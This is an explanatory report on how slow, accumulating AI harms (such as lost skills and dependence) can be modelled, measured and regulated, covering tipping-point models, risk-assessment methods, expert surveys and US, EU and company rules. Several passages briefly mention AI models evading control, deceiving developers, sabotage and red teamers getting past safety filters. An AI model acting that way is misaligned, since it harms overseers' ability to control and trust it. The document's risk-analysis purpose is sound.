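Many systems have no threshold. In the simpler equation dx/dt = a − x, doubling the pressure a doubles x, removing it brings x back to zero, and the recovery rate is always 1. The institution with one source of strain works the same way. Its strain heals at 10% a year whether it is at 20 units or 79, so no early-warning statistic would show that it was about to pass the 80-unit limit. An assessor would have to know the limit and measure the strain.

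### Does reliance on AI have a tipping point?

Several research groups modeled this question in 2026. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy others who do better. In the model, people gain skill through practice and lose it by relying on AI. As more people use AI, their work also becomes more alike, which makes it less valuable.

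When Frigerio and colleagues modelled everyone as having the average skill, they found strong hysteresis. The population switched to heavy AI use when AI's benefit rose above 0.925, on a scale where an expert working alone earns 1, but switched back only when the benefit fell to 0.325. When they modelled each person's skill separately, with skills changing about as fast as people changed their way of working, the two thresholds were closer together, at 0.96 and 0.79. People who still work alone stay in practice, so they remain worth copying even when average skill has fallen.

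If skills adapt even faster, or the penalty for similar work is larger, the gap closes and the threshold disappears. Making AI's output more varied has the opposite effect because it removes the penalty that was holding back adoption, so heavy use becomes harder to reverse.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) explains where the two thresholds come from. In the basic version of its model, there is no penalty for similar work and people only copy one another. A population of experts adopts AI only if it earns more than they do, so the upper threshold is 1. Going back is harder because someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. Enough others will follow only if that person's skill, averaged over the time they go without AI, is worth more than AI. With the model's standard settings, this happens only when AI's benefit falls below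 0.32.

If people relearn twice as fast, the population can return when AI's benefit is 0.49. The speed at which skills erode doesn't change either threshold, but faster erosion makes it easier for the population to tip between them. With AI's benefit at 0.6, quadrupling the erosion rate lowers the tipping point from 71% of people adopting AI to 48%.

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, in a version of the model where people occasionally switch at random. He raised AI's benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 and later restored it. When the increase lasted 15 time units, the population always went back to working mostly without AI, and when it lasted 17, it never did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the threshold is about four months. That figure is only illustrative, because he did not calibrate the model to any data.

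Fast change can make it hard to see where a threshold lies in this model. When the benefit rose slowly, most people had adopted AI by the time the benefit reached 0.86, but when it rose about thirty times faster, this didn't happen until the benefit reached 1.11. An observer of the fast version would overestimate how much pressure the population can withstand.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gives the boldest estimate. Its model predicts that human skill collapses once AI's ability reaches about 85% of an expert's, or 82–92% under different assumptions. The paper measures AI's ability by dividing AI scores on four professional benchmarks by human scores. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 96% in April 2025, so by this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago.

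That needn't refute the estimate, since the model describes where skills eventually settle. But there are good reasons to doubt it. Park and colleagues fitted the speed of forgetting to single before-and-after comparisons, including the Polish colonoscopy study. One comparison can't distinguish a slide towards collapse from a small loss that soon levels off. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. Those scores changed gradually, and almost all of the change came before ChatGPT was released, so they can't reveal a sudden collapse caused by AI.

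The 85% is the level at which simulated skill falls most steeply, which isn't a tipping point in the strict sense either. Without random variation, the equations lose their high-skill state only when AI fully matches human ability. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold, and they call the 85% figure a hypothesis.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models a similar pattern in law. In the model, doctrine on human oversight of AI holds steady while cases gradually become harder to prove, then changes abruptly. Making cases somewhat easier to prove doesn't by itself restore the old doctrine.

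These papers show that fairly ordinary assumptions can produce a threshold, but none of them found one in data. Frigerio and colleagues show that equally ordinary assumptions can remove it. Whether a threshold exists depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly people relearn a skill compared with how often they reconsider using AI.

### Thresholds that people find and limits that they choose

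The 0.385 threshold in the cubic model is a property of the system itself, while officials chose the 75 MW threshold above which Texas paused new grid connections. The grid's behavior doesn't change suddenly at 75 MW.

Kasirzadeh's account conflates the limits people choose with the tipping points themselves. Her hypothesis depends on thresholds, but she leaves their values open. In a footnote on what "setting" a threshold would involve, she lists risk assessment, historical trends, expert consensus and regular updating. This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but it can't establish where a tipping point is, because experts could all agree on a number and be wrong.

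Officials who mistake a chosen limit for a natural threshold may assume that everything below it is safe. Critics may dismiss a chosen limit as arbitrary because nothing dramatic happens when someone crosses it, although speed limits are arbitrary in the same sense and still save lives.

If there is a natural threshold, the limit that triggers action must be set well below it. For example, if the pressure in the cubic model rises by 0.01 a year and a remedy takes five years to work, the limit can be no higher than 0.335. At that pressure, the variance is only about three times its starting value, an increase that might not show up in a short, noisy record.

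### What researchers would have to measure

Thresholds are easiest to find where the same kind of transition happens many times. *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues making this point about lakes, fields and human physiology. A country's move to heavy reliance on AI may happen only once, but thousands of hospitals, schools and companies are adopting AI at different times and speeds, so researchers could look for thresholds there.

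For the hospital example, they would need to record how often doctors use AI (x), how strongly costs and staffing push them to use it (a), and how well they read scans without it. They could also measure recovery directly, as in the marshes. Suppose doctors use AI more during a staff shortage and return to their old habits within two weeks, but a few years later that return takes two months. That would be a much more convincing warning sign than a small rise in variance.

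Readings have to be frequent to show that recovery is slowing. Suppose a disturbance at first takes one month to fade by half, and later takes four. The correlation between successive monthly readings would rise from 0.50 to 0.84, but the correlation between yearly readings would rise only from about zero to 0.13. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that unused cognitive skills halve within weeks or months, so an annual exam or survey would probably be too infrequent.

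Averages could mislead too. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill ended in opposite states, depending on who had the skill. A given amount of skill counted nearly three times as much towards a return if it belonged to people who still worked without AI. A hospital system would therefore need to measure skill separately in regular AI users and everyone else.

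To test for hysteresis, researchers would need cases where the pressure falls, such as when prices rise or a school withdraws its AI tools. If people, given enough time to relearn, go back to working as they did when the pressure was last that low, there is no hysteresis. How quickly AI was introduced also matters. The fall in adenoma detection at the Polish centres followed a sudden introduction of AI, so its suddenness isn't evidence of a tipping point.

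Measuring human influence over institutions would be harder than measuring doctors' skills. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to find the thresholds beyond which people critically lose influence. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that long-term studies or methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect the loss early in military settings, but they say that researchers first need a formal definition of disempowerment. An army could, for example, count how often officers overrule an AI's recommendations. But that number might fall because the officers have lost control or because the recommendations have improved, and we couldn't tell which from the count alone.

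## How can a risk assessment measure harms that build up slowly?

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are losing skills has to follow them for years. Most AI assessments look only at a single model around the time of its release. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks and red teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave) can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. Audits typically look at one aspect of a system or company. In their view, all of these methods rely on the assumption that harms are uncommon, obvious when they happen, and easy to patch afterwards. Slow harms may not fit this assumption, because they may be common, hard to notice and difficult to undo.

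Suppose a developer releases a new version of its assistant twice a year, and people check each version's answers 2% less often than the previous version's. The developer's safety policy allows any change below 5%, so every version passes. After ten years and twenty releases, people check a third less often than they did at the start. The developer would have noticed the decline if it had compared each version with the first one.

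Harm can also spread across many organisations. Suppose a pensioner deals with twelve of them, and each replaces its phone line with an AI system that takes her an extra 20 minutes a month to use. None would count 20 minutes as a serious harm, but she loses four hours a month. To find this out, an assessor would have to start with her rather than with any of the systems.

### Adding up exposures

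Environmental health researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Regulators usually set limits for one chemical at a time, but people take in many chemicals at once. In a cumulative risk assessment, assessors therefore start with a group of people and consider everything they are exposed to. They may also consider conditions, such as poverty, that make those people easier to harm.

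The simplest way to assess the combined risk from several chemicals is the hazard index. For each chemical, the assessor divides the amount people take in by a reference limit, which is an amount that regulators expect to be safe. The index is the sum of these fractions. If three chemicals have fractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the index is 1.2, which is above 1 even though each chemical is below its own limit.

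The same sum would work for AI if we had the limits. Suppose researchers had found that teenagers start to lose sleep after 60 minutes a day with a companion chatbot, 100 minutes with an AI-curated video feed, or 50 minutes with a game that uses AI characters. If a girl spends 30, 40 and 15 minutes a day on them, each company could truthfully report that she is within its limit, but her index is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2.

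An index of 1.2 is a reason for the assessor to look more closely. It doesn't mean that she has a 20% chance of harm or will lose 20% of her sleep. Reference limits for chemicals usually include a safety margin, so someone whose total is slightly above 1 may come to no harm at all.

Adding the fractions makes sense only if they contribute to the same harm. If the 0.5 were for lost sleep, the 0.4 for lost privacy and the 0.3 for lost skill at mental arithmetic, the total wouldn't measure any harm to her. Chemical risk assessors therefore calculate a separate index for each organ or type of effect, but separate indexes can hide links between the effects, for example if tired pupils also learn less.

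Simple addition also fails when one pressure changes the effect of another. Suppose an institution like the one in the first worked example stops working above 80 units of strain. Four units arrive each year and 10% of the accumulated strain heals, so strain settles at 40. One new AI system raises the inflow to six units, which by itself would raise strain to 60. Another leads the institution to cut repair staff, so only 7% heals each year, which by itself would raise strain to 57. Adding the two increases to the original 40 gives 77, just under the limit. But with both systems, strain settles at 6 ÷ 0.07, or about 86, and the institution fails.

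The index also covers only one point in time. Two people with the same exposure today get the same score, even if one has had that exposure for twenty years and the other started last week. For a harm that heals slowly, that difference could matter more than anything the index measures.

But the biggest obstacle for AI is the lack of reference limits. Nobody knows how many minutes with a chatbot are safe, and minutes may be the wrong measure, since what people use a chatbot for seems to matter at least as much as how long they use it. For now, the more useful part of cumulative risk assessment is probably its starting point. Without calculating an index, a city could list every AI system that someone claiming housing benefit has to deal with, and ask claimants what the whole experience is like.

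### Simulating the build-up

System dynamics, the method behind the stock-and-flow examples, deals with both time and interaction. A modeller begins by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, and marks each arrow with a plus sign if the two things it connects move in the same direction or a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is called reinforcing because it amplifies a change, and a loop with an odd number is called balancing because it counteracts one.

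One worry is that companies will hire too few beginners to replace today's experts. A shortage of experts could lead companies to rely more on AI and so hire even fewer beginners. This loop has two minus signs, so it makes the shortage worse. A shortage could also raise experts' pay and attract more people to the profession, a loop with one minus sign, which eases the shortage. Both loops are plausible, and they could operate at once.

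The modeller then turns the diagram into stocks, flows and equations. This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out both of those loops. A profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 4% leave, and 40 people who began training ten years earlier replace them. Companies then halve the number of beginners they hire. For ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because people hired before the cut are still finishing their training. After that it falls, reaching 721 in year 30.

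A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time to see how much the answer depends on it. In each row, the hiring before the cut is just enough to replace the people who leave.

| Assumption | Main value | Range tested | Experts in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in hiring | 50% | 25% to 75% | 861 to 582 |
| Years of training | 10 | 5 to 15 | 680 to 771 |
| Experts who leave each year | 4% | 3% to 5% | 772 to 679 |

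Over these ranges, the size of the hiring cut matters about three times as much as either of the other assumptions. An assessor who can fund one more study should use it to find out how many beginners companies are hiring.

Suppose companies in the model wait for a visible shortage and restore hiring only when the number of experts drops below 900, in year 16. The new recruits start to qualify in year 27, and by then the number of experts has fallen to 760.

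Before relying on the model, the modeller would calibrate it by adjusting the uncertain values until it reproduces past data. A good test is to calibrate it on the earlier years and see whether it predicts the later ones. But calibration can mislead when harms build up slowly. In the example, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for the first ten years whether companies cut hiring by 25% or 75%. A model calibrated only on those ten years of expert numbers would fit perfectly with either cut, so the fit would not help us tell which cut to expect.

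The main weakness of system dynamics is that the results depend on which feedback loops the modeller includes, and a sensitivity test of the numbers won't reveal a missing loop. The best available check is to build several models with different loops and see which conclusions hold in all of them.

Some models also contain quantities that nobody can measure, such as society's "control" over AI. A simulated curve for control deserves much less trust than a curve for something countable, such as the number of qualified radiologists. Sienicki and Sienicki express the gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them as one quantity minus the other, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only shorthand. Even the direction of such a gap can mislead, because a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and a constant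 gap may already be dangerous.

### Tracing one system's harm through society

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries where disasters are rare but severe. Engineers at a nuclear plant map the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each step, and add safeguards where they would help most. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to general-purpose AI, which is harder to assess because engineers can't break it into parts with known failure rates.

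Assessors use information about one AI system, test results, and their own judgement. They work through a list of the system's features in four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of life it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm could follow if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from dangerous abilities as well as from poor performance at useful tasks.

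Assessors then write out each path from the system to the harm. They can start from a capability and work forwards, or start from a harm, such as a failed power grid, and work backwards to what would have made it possible. To get the probability of the whole path, they multiply the probabilities of its steps, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if there is a 50% chance that a capability exists, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 2% chance that the misuse causes serious harm, the path has a probability of 0.1%.

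Evidence from other methods can inform a single step. If red teamers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that rate to help estimate how likely a criminal is to get past it, though they would have to adjust for differences between the test and real attacks.

The part most relevant to slow harms is a list of what Wisakanto and colleagues call propagation operators, which are ways risk can spread or grow as it moves through society. *Accumulation* is many small harms adding up to a large one. *Accrual* is an unlikely event becoming likely because it has so many chances to happen. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance within five years and a 26% chance within thirty. *Correlation* covers harms that appear only when many copies of a system make similar decisions. *Entrainment* is pressure on people to keep using a system, for instance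 because their jobs have come to depend on it.

One of their examples combines several of these. A diagnostic system makes biased decisions about one group of patients. The errors add up over many patients and spread when other healthcare providers adopt similar models. Medical practice then adapts to rely on the systems, and the group's health suffers. A test of the original model could have found the bias, but would have provided little information about the other providers or the change in medical practice.

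Wisakanto and colleagues call the growing total in this example "accrual", although by their own definitions it is closer to "accumulation". The difference affects the calculation, because accumulation refers to the size of a total and accrual to the chance of a single event. They also use "compounding" for harms that appear only in combination with other problems, rather than for harm that speeds up its own growth.

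For each scenario, the assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a wide range of odds. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The output is a log of the reasoning and a report card that groups the results under six kinds of breakdown, including erosion of the social fabric and failure of governance.

When several scenarios cover the same group of features, the report card gives the highest risk level among them. This keeps a long list of minor problems from diluting a serious one, as a simple average would. But this rule works badly for harms that accumulate, because thirty scenarios at level 3 get the same score as one. Assessors can get around this by adding a scenario in which the others combine, but only if they think of it. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so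 an attentive reader could still notice the cluster.

Tracing how harm spreads is also optional. Wisakanto and colleagues offer several depths of assessment to suit different budgets, and the quicker ones leave out the propagation operators. A company could complete a quicker assessment without considering what happens after other companies adopt similar systems.

The main weakness is the method's heavy reliance on judgement. If the assessors overestimate each of three steps by a factor of ten, their answer is a thousand times too high, and there may be no past cases to reveal the mistake. If team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate under the framework, so the results are deliberately cautious. In their own comparison of methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate probabilistic assessment high for its coverage of threats to society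 and low for enforcing objectivity. When they described the workbook that implements the method, it was an early version in initial user testing, so we don't know whether two independent teams would reach similar results.

### Asking experts

If judgement is unavoidable, assessors can at least collect it systematically. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they see the other experts' answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. The responses are anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a prominent expert.

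*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such exercise on AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, participants assessed those within their expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

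"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. With business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic efforts, the average was still at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the concentration of power (11%).

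Three of those five are mostly slow harms. Experts expected the pragmatic measures to cut the risk posed by competition between developers from about 17% to 7%, but the risk posed by concentration of power only from 18% to 11%. Some explained that the companies that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself. These answers fit the accumulative view, but they are opinions about the future and can't confirm it.

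The definition of catastrophe makes the probabilities sound worse than they are. A loss of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, and hardly anyone would consider it as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues had to raise the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that. So a 12% probability of catastrophe doesn't mean a 12% chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

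We also can't add up the risks, because one event could count under several headings and the study didn't ask about combinations. Eighteen risks of 10% each therefore don't make a catastrophe almost certain. An average can hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel said 2% and the rest said 52%, the average would be 12%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

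The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Participants volunteered, rated only the risks they specialised in, and didn't have a track record as forecasters. Some risks had only 34 raters.

The five-year horizon is the main weakness for slow harms. Someone who expected AI to hollow out a profession by 2050 could still give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may also suit sudden events better than gradual social change, which is harder to picture. This may have affected their results. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when every participant named three top concerns, but only twentieth for severity. Experts may have been worried about something the scale couldn't express, or those who didn't specialise in overreliance may have been more worried about it than those who did.

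Asking similar experts the same questions every few years would make the method more useful, as Saeri and colleagues suggest. If the estimates for unemployment rose steadily while those for cyberattacks fell, these trends might be informative even if both sets of numbers were too high. A study with a 25-year horizon would also help, although its answers would be harder to check.

### Monitoring people and institutions for years

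All four methods need data on how people and institutions change. Some of the work can begin before release. Li and colleagues suggest running a system through long, controlled scenarios to see whether, for instance, it sounds more certain about an unresolved quarrel each time the user mentions it, or brings up a fear that the user disclosed in a different context. Simulated users are good enough for this because the test is of the system's behaviour. But they can't become lonely or forget how to read a scan, so claims about people need evidence from people.

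An AI system's memory settings, instructions and access to information can change its behaviour over many sessions even if the underlying model stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report which configuration they tested. In a study that lasts twenty years, researchers would also need to record every change of version, or they couldn't tell whether the people or the software had changed.

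Assessors have to measure a baseline before the change it is meant to reveal. A hospital that first tests its doctors' unaided skills three years after introducing AI may mistake a reduced level of skill for the normal one. Baselines are already hard to get for general chatbots because so many people use them, but plenty of schools, courts and clinics have yet to introduce AI for particular tasks. Testing people there before they do would be fairly cheap.

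Researchers then need to measure the same people again. Suppose a hospital network has 100 doctors. Eighty of them score 75 on a test of unaided diagnosis and twenty score 50, so the average is 70. Over the next five years, the twenty weakest leave and the other eighty each lose five points. The average is still 70, although everyone who stayed has got worse. An annual report on average skill would miss this decline, but a study that followed individual doctors would find it.

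Following people for decades is difficult because they move, lose interest or die. If a study of 5,000 people loses 10% of those remaining each year, about 600 are left after twenty years, and they may differ from those who dropped out. Researchers can recruit new participants regularly, but they won't have a baseline from before AI for these people. Institutions are easier to follow, since hospitals, for example, rarely close and often already keep records.

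A comparison group helps separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes over the same years. If unaided scores fall by six points in hospitals that introduced AI and by four points in similar hospitals that didn't, our best estimate is that AI caused a two-point fall. The estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends before AI arrived. Eventually there may be no hospitals without AI left to compare. A health service could preserve the comparison for a few years by introducing a system to its hospitals in random order, as long as the delay doesn't deny patients a treatment that clearly works.

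Li and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: what the system does, how people use it, and what happens to them. For example, a study might find that an assistant agrees with everything, that a user asks it for advice more often, and that she is less satisfied with her friends. These are separate findings, and the first two may not involve any harm. Researchers should decide in advance which changes would count as harm, and look for benefits too. Otherwise they could interpret almost any change as damage afterwards.

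How much monitoring is reasonable depends on the product. Li and colleagues would require less monitoring for a tool that does a single, limited task than for an assistant that gives someone personal advice for years. They respond to the objection that long studies would delay useful products by saying that developers can try out reversible safeguards while the studies are under way.

The harm to privacy is harder to avoid, because detecting a pattern over five years requires keeping records from those five years. A complete history of a person's conversations may reveal her illnesses, debts and affairs, and details she shared for separate purposes can reveal much more when combined. An employer, an insurer or a government might want that history for reasons unrelated to safety. Li and colleagues warn that monitoring can create a new risk in this way, and they call for consent, secure access,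 limits on how long researchers keep data, and collecting no more than the study needs.

These protections limit what researchers can learn later. A study could have each person's phone count how often she asks for reassurance and send researchers only the weekly total. That would protect her quite well, but if someone suggested in year ten that the content of her requests mattered most, the researchers couldn't go back and check. One compromise is to collect detailed histories from a small group of well-informed volunteers and only simple counts from everyone else. For skills, researchers may not need conversations at all, because a short test without AI every six months would measure the loss directly.

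## Do current laws and company policies cover slow harms?

Testing people's skills every six months for twenty years is expensive, and few AI companies will do it unless a law or their own policies require it. A rule that covered slow harms would have to include harm that no single incident causes, and require someone to review the combined effect of many AI systems repeatedly over the years. Most current rules require regular reviews, but mainly to prevent sudden disasters.

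### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

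The damage must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same definition almost word for word. According to Capitol News Illinois (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so the definition could become a national standard in practice.

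Suppose an assistant's poor financial advice costs two million people $1,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the legal threshold, but no single incident caused it. Even if a court treated all the losses as one incident, poor advice still wouldn't be one of the three things on the list.

A run of linked events is harder to classify because none of the three laws defines "single incident". A court might decide that a month of cyberattacks by the same AI agents is one incident. The model also doesn't have to be the only cause. If an AI-driven attack on a fragile power grid killed 60 people, the attack could count even though a stronger grid would have survived it. But no court could reasonably treat a ten-year decline in doctors' skills as a single incident.

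Politicians set the threshold for the number of victims, and they changed it during negotiations. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* shows that New York's original bill used 100 or more. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto that bill or replace it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The compromise replaced much of the bill's text. Lowering the threshold to 50 extended coverage to smaller disasters, but even a threshold of one death wouldn't cover harms that don't come from a single incident.

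All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risks. They differ more in their rules for checking and revising it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Developer reviews its framework | Every year | Every year | Every year |
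| Developer reports a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| State considers changes to the law | Yearly from 2027, for definitions of the models and developers covered | Yearly from 2028, for any part of the law | Yearly from 2029, for any part of the law |

The bottom row matters most for slow harms. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that list doesn't include "catastrophic risk". Officials in New York and Illinois can recommend any change, so they could propose counting harms that build up.

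The states will also combine the incident reports they receive from different developers and publish anonymised summaries. These could reveal an industry-wide trend, such as a rise in models that deceive their developers, but not a rise in the number of people dependent on chatbots, because nobody has to report that.

Companies may also delete records before anyone notices a slow harm. A California developer that blacks out part of a published document has to keep the full version for only five years. Illinois developers must keep each audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If someone noticed in 2045 that a profession had lost its skills, the companies might already have deleted the records of what they knew in 2027.

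Employment, privacy and consumer protection laws in these states still cover some slow harms, but they too usually depend on an identifiable injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

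The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk could cover a gradual loss of public trust, because it doesn't require a single incident. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

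However, the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. Hacker and colleagues argue that the word "specific" makes the definition too narrow, and they consider three ways to read it.

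Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk most likely qualifies if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks, so hardly any risk would qualify if the whole category had to be unique to the most advanced models. Almost any risk would qualify if it only had to come from abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, but the Commission's guidelines point against that reading.

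This reading suits bioweapons, where a more capable model may give an attacker much more help, but it suits many slow harms badly. For example, trainee doctors who rely on an AI system might not learn to read scans as well, and the loss might be just as large with a five-year-old system as with the newest one. That harm could affect every hospital in Europe and still not be a systemic risk under the Act.

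False statements by AI systems, often called hallucinations, raise a similar problem. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, so the risk per answer falls as models improve. But if people asked the better model three times as many questions, they would receive more than twice as many false answers. The better model's mistakes may also be more convincing, and Hacker and colleagues suggest this as a possible but narrow way for hallucinations to count under the Act.

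They also point out that a model could lose its systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it, even if people use it exactly as before. The fixed computing threshold should limit this problem, because the computing used to train a model doesn't shrink with age. Still, slow harm depends heavily on how many people use a system and for how long. The Act considers reach, but a risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities to count as systemic.

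### The case for a narrow law

Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk broadly and specifying separately which developers have legal duties. They accept that limiting those duties spares small companies a disproportionate burden, makes it clear to developers whether they are covered, and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. Under their proposal, a regulator could recognise a slow harm without having to regulate every model that contributes to it.

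A stronger argument for narrow definitions is that a company can test before release whether its model helps people make a weapon, but not whether people will trust the courts less in 2045. Researchers can't yet reliably attribute that kind of change to AI, let alone to one company, so fining a developer for it would be close to arbitrary. Broad definitions also give officials more discretion over whom to pursue. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Palumbo's worry about how much political discretion vague rules on systemic risk delegate.

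Their own alternative partly shares this problem. Its criteria are whether a harm is large in scale, collective, hard to reverse and spread through complex connections. Large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage all qualify, so the criteria would be little help to a regulator with the budget to tackle only one.

But these objections apply mainly to penalties for causing slow harm. A duty to measure it is much easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove who caused a trend before requiring companies to look for one. For a regulator, checking whether a company ran the same survey of its users every year and published the results is as easy as checking whether it published a safety framework.

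### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its list of characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk includes "compounding effects" and "difficulty of reversal", which is unusually close to the accumulative view. The list also includes high velocity, so a slow harm would fit only some of the characteristics.

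The Code names four risks that developers must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will happen much in practice. They describe this as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention for harms already occurring. The broader version would have made developers' costs harder to predict.

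Companies that sign the Code must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They can use these reviews to ask about dependence on AI or lost skills, but they don't have to track either one unless they identify it as a systemic risk.

### Yearly assessments of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to covering slow harms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year. These risks include effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and mental health, and the Act's introductory text mentions behavioural addiction. A platform therefore can't leave a harm out of its assessment just because it built up through millions of ordinary sessions.

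Each platform assesses its own service, so the assessments don't necessarily capture the combined effect on a teenager who uses five of them. But the board of national regulators must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across platforms. The DSA also lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, which could support the long-term studies that chatbot research mostly lacks.

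The DSA's weakness is its limited coverage of AI systems. It applies to a chatbot built into a very large platform or search engine, but not automatically to a standalone chatbot. A companion app with two million devoted users would fall far below the user threshold, even if it harmed each user more than a search engine does.

When a very large platform builds in an AI model, the AI Act presumes that the platform's DSA assessment is enough unless other significant risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the platform examines how the model and the platform affect each other. An assistant might give slightly biased answers that do little damage in private conversations. If the platform's recommendation system then promotes those answers to the people most likely to accept them, separate tests of the assistant and the recommendation system could miss the combined effect.

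A yearly assessment can also miss a slow trend if a platform compares each year only with the year before, as the developer did in the earlier example, where users gradually checked fewer answers. The DSA requires platforms to keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, so a platform may no longer have the documents it needs for a comparison with the starting point.

### What companies track

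Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Computer scientist Stephen Casper said in the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (October 2026) that companies' evaluations and reporting mainly concern biological, chemical and cyber risks. The frameworks also focus mainly on these risks, with some additions.

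The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, models that resist human control, and harmful manipulation.

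The companies usually repeat their assessments because a new model may be more dangerous, not because people have used the old one for longer. None of these frameworks commits its company to following the same users for years, or to measuring the combined effect of its own and its rivals' products on them.

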